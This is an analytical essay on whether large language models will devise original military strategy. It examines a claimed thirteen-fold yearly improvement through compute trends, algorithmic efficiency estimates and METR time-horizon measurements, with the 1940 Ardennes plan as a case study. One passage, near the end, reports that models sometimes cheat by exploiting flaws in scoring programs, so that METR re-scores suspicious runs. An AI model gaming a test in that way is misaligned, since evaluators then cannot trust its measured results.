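# Whether large language models will produce novel strategic insight for warfare, and how fast they are improving

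## The forecast and the terms it uses

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought such models to a mass public, and by April 2023 a U.S. Marine Corps school had tried one in a planning exercise. Models have improved fast since then. Some forecasters argue that they will soon do more than help officers write plans and will produce original ideas about how to fight. These would be ideas that competent experts did not already have, that would work, and that would matter to the outcome of a war or campaign.

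The argument for this forecast has four steps:

1. Models improve at a rate that researchers have measured, by one figure about thirteen-fold a year.
2. The rate will continue.
3. The improvement includes the ability to devise original strategy.
4. Models will therefore reach that ability by a date that follows from the rate.

Strategists often leave steps like these unstated. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine traces much of their interest in AI to an "implicit chain of reasoning" that starts from the assumption that machines can reproduce biological intelligence and ends with new kinds of armed force. Each of the four steps can be wrong even if the others are right. Understanding how requires some terms from computing and military planning.

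### Language models, reasoning and agents

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the output of one affects the other. Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting the weights until it produces the output they want. They first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then train it on sample instructions and people's ratings of answers so that it responds to requests.

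Military writers in 2023 were mostly describing this kind of system. Justin Lynch, a former Army officer at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, said in *Beyond ChatGPT* (Breaking Defense, 2023) that a model does not understand the tasks in a logistics plan, but has been trained on enough human-written checklists to generate a similar one. If models do nothing more than this, they seem unlikely to produce new ideas.

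Reasoning training, which spread through the industry from late 2024, lets a model learn from its own attempts as well as from human text. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working at length before it answers, and training strengthens the working that led to right answers. The method needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but nobody has one for a military campaign plan.

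A model uses tools through a surrounding program, which lets it run a web search, query a database or execute code and returns the result as text. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes agentic systems as ones that plan and execute tasks on their own through tools and other models. A chatbot without tools could draft a paragraph about fuel for a brigade, while an agent could also look up the stocks, calculate consumption, find a shortfall and change the draft. "Planning" here means arranging the steps of a task, and a model may do this well without being able to give worthwhile advice on where an army should attack.

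### Levels of war and the work of a staff

Doctrine, the official body of principles that guides armed forces, divides war into three levels. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a nation or group of nations sets its security objectives at the strategic level and commits military and other resources to reaching them. At the tactical level, units plan and fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, which links the other two, commanders plan and conduct campaigns. U.S. Marine Corps doctrine defines a campaign as a series of related military operations within a given time and space, aimed at a strategic or operational objective.

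In the forecast, "strategic" has a looser meaning than in military doctrine. It covers ideas about the conduct of a whole war and ideas for a single campaign, which doctrine would mostly call operational. A clever trick in one engagement does not count.

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information for the commander, work out what is possible and write the orders. NATO expects the commander to frame the larger problem and form the operational ideas, and to leave the detailed planning and assessments to the staff. Some of this work is close to calculation. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes a "science" of operations, with force ratios, weapon ranges and movement tables as examples, and an "art" that leaders need because no table removes uncertainty.

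The sequence is similar in many armed forces. In the version the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy teaches, planners first analyse the mission and then develop courses of action. A course of action is an outline of one way the force could accomplish its mission, and staffs usually prepare several. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine requires each one to be suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable from the others. The planners then wargame each one against courses of action the enemy might choose, to find its weaknesses and risks. Finally, the commander picks one, and the staff turns it into a full plan with orders.

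A wargame is a structured simulation of conflict in which players' decisions change what happens next. It may need only a map and an umpire, or it may run on a computer. In NATO's definition, "people" make the decisions, but researchers have since used language models as players. The results of these games are one source of evidence on the forecast.

### The idea and the staff work: France, 1940

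The German campaign of 1940 shows why good planning alone would not fulfil the forecast. In autumn 1939 the German army's high command planned to make its main attack in the north, through Belgium, roughly where the Allies expected it. Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of an army group farther south, proposed shifting the main attack to the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills and poor roads that French commanders thought unsuitable for a rapid armoured attack. An advance in the north would draw the best Allied forces into Belgium, while the tanks crossed the Meuse around Sedan and drove for the Channel behind those forces.

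The high command resisted the proposal for months. Hitler, who had been thinking about Sedan himself, backed it after hearing it from Manstein in February 1940. The general staff then rebuilt the plan around it. The attack began on 10 May. German troops crossed the Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel coast a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

Manstein's idea can be stated in three sentences, but carrying it out took a huge amount of staff work. Officers had to get tens of thousands of vehicles along a few narrow roads in the right order, with fuel, bridging equipment and air cover. The idea would have failed without that work. Competent officers had done the same kind of work for the earlier plan, though, and doing it faster or more accurately would not have turned that plan into Manstein's.

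Manstein was himself a staff officer, so the distinction between the idea and staff work is not one of rank. NATO's current doctrine likewise describes operational art, the skill of linking strategy to tactics, as a creative effort by planners in general. The people best qualified to judge Manstein's idea opposed it at first, and they had reasonable grounds, since a traffic jam in the Ardennes under air attack could have ruined the whole offensive.

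### What military writers expected in 2023

Early military writing on language models was mostly about automating staff work. Bryce Johnston, a U.S. Army officer, predicted in The Strategy Bridge's *How to Describe the Future?* that models would affect the battlefield more than autonomous drones would, because they would automate the work that keeps leaders from thinking about tactics and strategy. Staffs would produce and analyse courses of action faster, and leaders would still do the thinking, with more time for it.

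The Special Competitive Studies Project made a similar forecast that autumn, which its analysts explained to Breaking Defense. They expected three tiers of use: models would first summarise intelligence reports and logistics inventories, then pick out the right sources from the hundreds of databases and tools in an operations centre, and finally act as agents that fill gaps in information or organise supply convoys. The analysts called this a "cognitive copilot" and wanted a trained human to check every plan. They still expected it to save time, since checking a draft takes less time than writing one.

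Jensen and Tadross (2023), in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, reported on the Marine Corps exercise and concluded that the model augments planners but does not replace them. They also suggested that if developers loaded a model with historical cases, a planner could ask it how earlier blockades had failed and use the answers to generate new concepts of operations. The planner would still ask the questions, and the novelty would come from recombining old cases.

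The claim about original strategy is that the model itself will devise it. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes AI agents taking part in operational design and "shaping strategy" instead of carrying out set tasks. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a former Pentagon official, described how this could happen gradually. AI drafts plans, commanders review them, and over time the commanders may find the machine's plans better than their own and trust them more. By contrast, *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), written after several years of U.S. Army experiments, still describes models as probabilistic pattern-matchers that give an appearance of intelligence.

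The copilot view relied on experienced officers to check a model's output, and the stronger claim weakens that safeguard. An officer can check a movement table against road capacity, or a summary against the reports behind it, but may misjudge an idea that contradicts what experienced officers believe, as the German high command did in the winter of 1939–40. If a model produced ten strange courses of action and one was brilliant, its users would still have to work out which one.

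### Where the argument can fail

The argument succeeds only if all four steps hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones do, the whole argument has about a 41% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). The chance that the conclusion is true differs a little, because it could be true even if a step fails. For example, progress could slow down and models could still produce original strategy if the threshold for it were low.

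**The thirteen-fold figure may measure growth in inputs rather than ability.** The Centre for Future Generations estimates an "effective capability gain" of 12 to 15 times a year, a range that includes the thirteen-fold figure. Its estimate combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms, which are inputs to a model and not tests of what it can do. A model with thirteen times the effective compute of its predecessor need not be thirteen times better at any given task. METR, a research group in Berkeley, tests ability more directly. According to IEEE Spectrum, it records how long people take to do tasks of varying complexity and then gives models the same tasks. The results are in units of human working time and cannot be calculated from the growth in inputs.

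**The thirteen-fold growth rate may not last.** Each further year of growth in training compute needs more money, chips and electricity than the year before. The essay in Military Strategy Magazine also describes an argument for a ceiling in principle, made by the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who holds that computation alone can never amount to understanding. On his view, AI systems will keep improving at particular jobs, but they will always make foolish and sometimes catastrophic mistakes and will never carry knowledge freely from one field to another. The essay takes no side on whether he is right. Its examples of foolish mistakes, such as an image classifier that took an apple for an iPod because of a paper label, come from systems that are now old. Bishop's argument is also not enough to rule out the forecast, because a system that understood nothing could still produce a winning plan,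 provided that somebody recognised it as one.

**Strategic ability may not improve along with other abilities.** This is the most disputed part of the argument. The Modern War Institute's *NeoCentaur* contends that generative models learn from existing knowledge, and that their algorithms "by design, will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances". It also quotes the scholars Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen as saying that command requires several kinds of logical inference and the judgement to know which one to use. If this is correct, models could become superb at programming and staff work while contributing nothing to strategy. But the claim can be tested because it concerns how models behave, and their original results in other fields count against the general version of it.

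Optimists cite game-playing programs, which show that a machine can find ways of fighting that human experts had missed. Scharre notes that AlphaZero, a chess program, beats people with the same pieces on the same board, and that human players of the computer games StarCraft and Dota 2 described constant pressure from AI opponents that never needed a rest. But those programs were not language models. AlphaZero learned by playing a huge number of games against itself, under fixed rules and with a clear winner each time, and generals cannot replay a war that way.

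Another reason for doubt is that strategy may have little left to discover. A reader commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that better weapons matter most in winning wars, followed by numbers, then skilful movement and encirclement, and that humans can understand all of these and military academies already teach them. The comment is a weak source, but the point is serious. In the campaign of 1940, the Allies had more tanks and artillery than Germany and lost in six weeks. That is evidence against the reader's ranking, but it does not show that there are ideas only a machine could find.

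**The date may not follow.** Suppose that effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that original strategy needs *K* times as much of it as today's best models have. The wait in years is then

*t* = ln *K* / ln *g*.

With *g* = 13, a thousand-fold gap closes in about 2.7 years and a million-fold gap in about 5.4. If growth slows to four-fold a year, the same gaps take about 5 and 10 years. A thousand-fold error in *K* moves the date by less than three years at the faster rate, which favours the forecasters. But nobody has measured *K*, and the formula assumes that some finite amount of effective compute is enough to produce original strategy. If original strategy depends on something else, such as secret intelligence or feedback from real battles, then no such *K* exists and the formula gives no date.

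Knowing when models will gain this ability is not enough to predict when it will change a war. Scharre, who looks 15 to 30 years ahead, thinks armed forces are limited less by access to AI than by the difficulty of finding good ways to use it. He cites the aircraft carrier, where Britain led at first but fell behind Japan and the United States because of bureaucratic and cultural quarrels. He thinks armies adapt faster in wartime because they have a stronger motive and find out quickly what works.

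## Where the figure of thirteen-fold a year comes from

It is not clear who first said that language models improve thirteen-fold a year, or what that person was measuring. The figure most likely describes effective compute, the measure of inputs on which the Centre for Future Generations based its estimate. It could also describe the length of the tasks that models complete, which has grown at roughly the same rate.

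### Two growth rates that multiply to thirteen

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, and some from better hardware.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which later writers usually round to three.

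Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in the reference year. A year later it trains a new one with 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods that are three times as efficient. The new model's effective compute is the number of operations the developer would have needed to build an equally good model with the old methods, which is 1.32 × 10²⁶. Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of 4.4 × 3 = 13.2 over the year.

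The figure is sensitive to small changes in its inputs. Four-fold compute growth gives 12 and five-fold gives 15, the two ends of the Centre for Future Generations' range. Using 2.8 for the efficiency gain, instead of rounding it to three, gives 12.4 with the same 4.4-fold compute growth. Thirteen is therefore a reasonable central value, but its second digit is not reliable.

### A doubling every 99 days

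Growing thirteen-fold a year means doubling about every 99 days (365 × ln 2 / ln 13). That rate is within the range of published trends for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's best-known trend is a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, and its fastest estimates for recent models are close to a doubling every three months.

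A forecaster who had this trend in mind would at least be relying on tests of finished models. But a thirteen-fold longer horizon means that a model that could do one-hour tasks can now do thirteen-hour tasks of the same kind, not that it is thirteen times better at anything else.

Press reports often drop this distinction. IEEE Spectrum described METR's result as the "capabilities" of key models doubling every seven months, though it added that the metric was METR's own. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) opened with models' "abilities" doubling. Efficiency estimates have been misreported in the same way. Ethan Mollick, who writes a popular blog on AI, told readers that capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. That range matches Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of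 performance, which doesn't measure how fast performance itself improves.

The thirteen-fold figure could have come from either route, but the effective-compute route is more likely because it gives the number directly from two widely quoted estimates.

### Growth in training compute

The compute term is the better known of the two. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). For the ten largest models at any given time, growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Training compute for notable language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, probably because they started small and were catching up with other models. For the largest language models, growth slowed to about five-fold a year around mid-2020.

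The analysts checked the trend against later models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At four-fold growth a year, the largest model of March 2023 would take 10²⁵ operations, and at five-fold growth it would take 3 × 10²⁵. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch estimates that it took 2 × 10²⁵.

Recent growth at the frontier drops to 3.3-fold a year if the analysts include two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which trained mostly on simulated games. The result is also uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

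More recent data show a similar long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying this by a three-fold yearly gain in efficiency gives fifteen-fold growth in effective compute. But a long-run average can hide a slow year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by a researcher who worked on several of the efficiency estimates, says that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute.

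The line between compute and efficiency also depends partly on how gains are counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger clusters of ever faster chips busy. If a company uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed this year as last year, but on a much bigger cluster, an outsider records growth in compute and no gain in efficiency, even though the company needed a lot of new software to maintain that share.

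### How Ho and colleagues estimated efficiency

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so Ho and colleagues inferred it from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. All of the models had known scores on long-used collections of text: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank.

The score was the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower is better. The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that earlier work had fitted to the results of many training runs:

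*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Under this equation, bigger models and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

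Ho and colleagues then added time. They assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and that this bonus grows by a constant percentage each year:

effective *N* = *N* × exp(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

effective *D* = *D* × exp(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ is the reference year. Fitting the equation to the 231 models gives values for *a* and *b*. If models from 2022 have lower loss than models from 2018 with the same size and data, the fit attributes the difference to better methods.

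The last step combines the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if methods doubled both effective parameters and effective data every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The central estimate was also a doubling about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

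The researchers tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models that they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those models' scores, but versions in which progress changed the exponents α and β did almost as well. The data therefore could not show whether better methods give every developer the same benefit or give larger training runs a larger one, a question that became important later.

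The study also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning and methods that have a finished model work through a problem before answering. So the "three" in 4.4 × 3 describes how quickly developers got better at training models to predict Wikipedia and similar text up to 2023, before reasoning training spread. Applying it to the models of 2026 requires a further assumption, and a much larger one is needed to apply it to strategy.

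### Later estimates, from three-fold to sixty-fold

The original interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual gains of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow 8-fold to 23-fold a year. Even this range turned out to be too narrow, because after a data update the interval around the three-fold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI.

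Other researchers have since tried different methods. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also arrived at three-fold. The same year, Ho and another group of co-authors got six-fold with their main method, and ten-fold and twenty-fold with two alternatives. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The researcher who wrote the Epoch newsletter article guesses ten-fold a year, counting all stages of training, but says his answer might change from day to day.

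| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year (range) | Effective compute growth if training compute grows 4.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with the later interval | 3 (1.5–64) | 13 (7–280) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 (2–40) | 13 (9–180) |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025, main method | 6 (2–50) | 26 (9–220) |
| Epoch AI newsletter, best guess | 10 (2–50) | 44 (9–220) |
| MIRI | 16–60 | 70–260 |

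The right-hand column shows how much the thirteen-fold figure depends on the choice of one study. Using the newsletter's best guess instead would give forty-four-fold growth.

Part of the spread comes from the method. One common approach is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast the compute required fell. Usually only a few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month apart with similar performance, and GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. A five-fold gain in a month, extrapolated to a year, is 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

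MIRI's estimate drew this kind of objection. In the discussion under the MIRI post, a rerun of the analysis without several disputed models still gave 44-fold. That answers the complaint about those models, but the remaining models still share a small number of data points.

The statistical approach of Ho and colleagues has a different weakness. It treats all developers as equally skilled at any given time, although some have much better methods and data than others. Whitfill argues that this could make such estimates too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than one such estimate.

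There is still a good case for efficiency gains of several-fold a year, because methods with different faults support it, as do simple comparisons between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Comparing models in this way gives a gain of two-fold to five-fold a year. The evidence rules out the possibility that efficiency isn't improving, but it can't distinguish a three-fold annual gain from a ten-fold one.

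### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying 4.4 by 3 treats compute and efficiency as separate. If efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run, they are not.

In November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues published *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for which they trained language models at a range of sizes, using both the older LSTM design and the transformer design that replaced it. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach the same loss, it needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating these trends to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of which comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

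Between the two measured points, compute grew thirty-fold and the efficiency gain grew about four-fold. If that pattern held, a developer that made its training runs 4.4 times larger would see its efficiency gain over the old design grow by a further factor of about 1.9 without inventing anything. An analyst who looked only at the results would count this as algorithmic progress.

The two growth rates in the forecast could therefore fall together. If money or electricity ran short and training compute stopped growing, better methods would still increase effective compute three-fold a year, provided the two factors were independent. If many of the gains from better methods depend on scale, that rate would fall too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which divides advances into those that need a lot of compute and those that do not, concludes that limits on hardware would slow progress without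 stopping it.

The experiments were small. The largest used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure relies on extending a line across five orders of magnitude. The researchers did not test better data or any training done after the text-prediction stage. Better data may matter more than either design change. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, and now to text that other models write for training. Better data would also explain how models could improve in a year when compute hardly grew.

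### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest estimates measure how quickly later developers can match what an earlier model did. MIRI calls this "catch-up" progress. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because the later developer has a model to learn from.

Counting gains like those from distillation as effective compute overstates how fast the best models improve. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. The apparent thirty-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, and distillation did not produce a model better than BERT.

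Devising original strategy is a frontier problem, and no existing model's outputs could teach another model to do it. The sixty-fold figure therefore can't be used to predict when the first capable model will appear. But if catch-up progress is really that fast, the first country to have such a model might keep its advantage for only a short time.

### What thirteen times the effective compute buys

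In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05. Multiplying compute by thirteen therefore multiplies loss by

13^(−0.05) ≈ 0.88,

which is a fall of about 12%. A second year of the same growth brings the total fall to about 23%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2²⁰), or 5.4 years at thirteen-fold a year.

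A model with a loss of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely options. Cutting the loss by 12% reduces that to 5.8, a real improvement but far smaller than thirteen-fold. Kaplan's equation also has no term for the unpredictability of text, which is the *E* in the scaling law above and sets a floor on the loss. Including one would make the total loss fall by less as models approach that floor.

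People who expect fast progress reply that small falls in loss can bring large gains on tasks, and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports them. GPT-4 used about 67 times the training compute of GPT-3. With efficiency gains of three-fold a year over the 2.8 years between them, effective compute grew about 1,400-fold, close to what thirteen-fold annual growth would produce in that time. Under Kaplan's exponent, that increase would reduce loss by only about 30%, but scores on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 to about 86% for GPT-4.

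The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. A model learns early to finish common phrases and get the grammar right. Later gains come more from the few tokens that require knowing a fact or following an argument, and whether an answer is correct depends on those tokens.

Long tasks magnify the effect. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step wrong 4% of the time will finish about 13% of such tasks. If its error rate falls to 1%, it will finish about 60%. But if its error rate falls only 12%, in line with the loss, it will still get 3.5% of steps wrong and finish about 17% of the tasks. So the reply works only where errors on the task fall much faster than the average loss. Errors on exam questions plainly have, but nobody has measured errors in military strategy.

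In the GPT comparison, ability improved far less than the inputs grew. Effective compute increased about 1,400-fold, while the share of wrong answers on MMLU fell from 56% to 14%, a four-fold improvement.

Developers can use extra effective compute for purposes other than improving a model's answers. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes three uses for better algorithms: running more copies of a model, running it faster, or making it more intelligent. Redwood expects developers to split the gains among all three. A military staff could benefit a great deal from the first two, which could give it a hundred courses of action in a morning instead of three. Whether any of them contained an idea like Manstein's would depend on how intelligent the model was.

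OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was an early hint that the third could disappoint. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes it as perhaps the only model at the time that clearly had ten times the effective compute of earlier ones, and says the returns seemed underwhelming. The article leaves open whether text prediction had stopped producing gains, or whether the increase was too small and OpenAI had not given the model enough reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces reasoning models. Progress since then supports the more optimistic explanations. On Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines results from many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

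That index rises by a roughly constant number of points a year while compute multiplies, whereas METR's time horizon itself multiplies. The same models therefore seem to improve at a steady pace on the index but at an accelerating pace on the time horizon, and neither measures original strategy.

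## How fast the models' measured abilities have risen

Three series of tests track what finished models can do: METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's capabilities index, and cyber attack tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All three show rapid improvement, but none tests military planning.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR uses more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. When there is no reliable time for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

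Each model attempts every task six times, with tools. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for a task, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a one-half chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

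The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 depends heavily on the success rate required. METR first estimated it at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 27% of eight-hour tasks and reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

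A staff officer who wants a movement table cares about the 80% or 99% time horizon. For someone looking for an original idea, one brilliant plan in a hundred attempts could be enough, and the 50% horizon is a poor guide to how close a model is to achieving that.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to do them, though it is often misread as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less time for the same work. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. Calculating fuel for a hundred battalions is therefore a short task repeated, whereas a campaign plan in which each choice changes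 the next is closer to a long task.

### From minutes to a working week

METR first reported the seven-month doubling, for models since 2019, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original tasks with a larger set. This raised GPT-5's result from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) to 5 hours 20 minutes.

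| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The horizon grew about 200-fold in the 2.9 years from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or a little over six-fold a year.

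On 20 November 2026, METR extended the series with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

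These results have come faster than well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reviewed her forecast of 14 January 2026. Her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. If a working week is 40 hours, the November figure is at the top of that range.

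### Which growth rate to use

A doubling time of *d* days means growth of 2^(365/*d*) a year. Small differences in *d* therefore produce large differences in the yearly factor.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, models since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
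| METR, models since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AISI's estimate from METR's 80% horizons, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| AISI's own cyber tasks, since late 2024 (estimate of February 2026) | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

The 99-day doubling time behind thirteen-fold growth falls between METR's two estimates for models since 2024, so it plausibly describes recent growth in software horizons. But it is at the fast end, and changing only the set of tasks raised METR's estimate from ten-fold to seventeen-fold.

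The choice of starting year matters even more. The 196-day trend includes the slow early years, when models could do only tasks that take people a few seconds. The 89-day trend covers the period when developers introduced reasoning training, but it is based on fewer models and a shorter time. Anyone forecasting two years ahead has to decide whether that period was typical.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it took up little of their computing budget, but once it takes up a large share, they can expand it only as fast as the whole budget grows. The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is somewhat longer than 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the comparison cannot show whether the slowdown has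 started. Growth was still much faster than the seven-month doubling trend.

### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in the spring of 2026. It had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated their length instead of timing people. The tasks also can't distinguish between models that complete nearly all of them. Cotra reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was close to completing every task in the set.

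The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the reanalysis could not test for that.

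A model may also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and re-score them. The horizon is longer if these runs count as successes than if they count as failures, and the difference can be large because there are only a few long tasks. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on different ways of scoring the cheating, and did not consider them robust.

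Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how much a model had improved. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks and rises almost steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

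GPT-4 started at a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth up to early 2025 was easier than it looks. Models since then have kept up the pace on the steeper part of the curve, which makes their recent progress more impressive. But even for software, a thirteenfold increase in the horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

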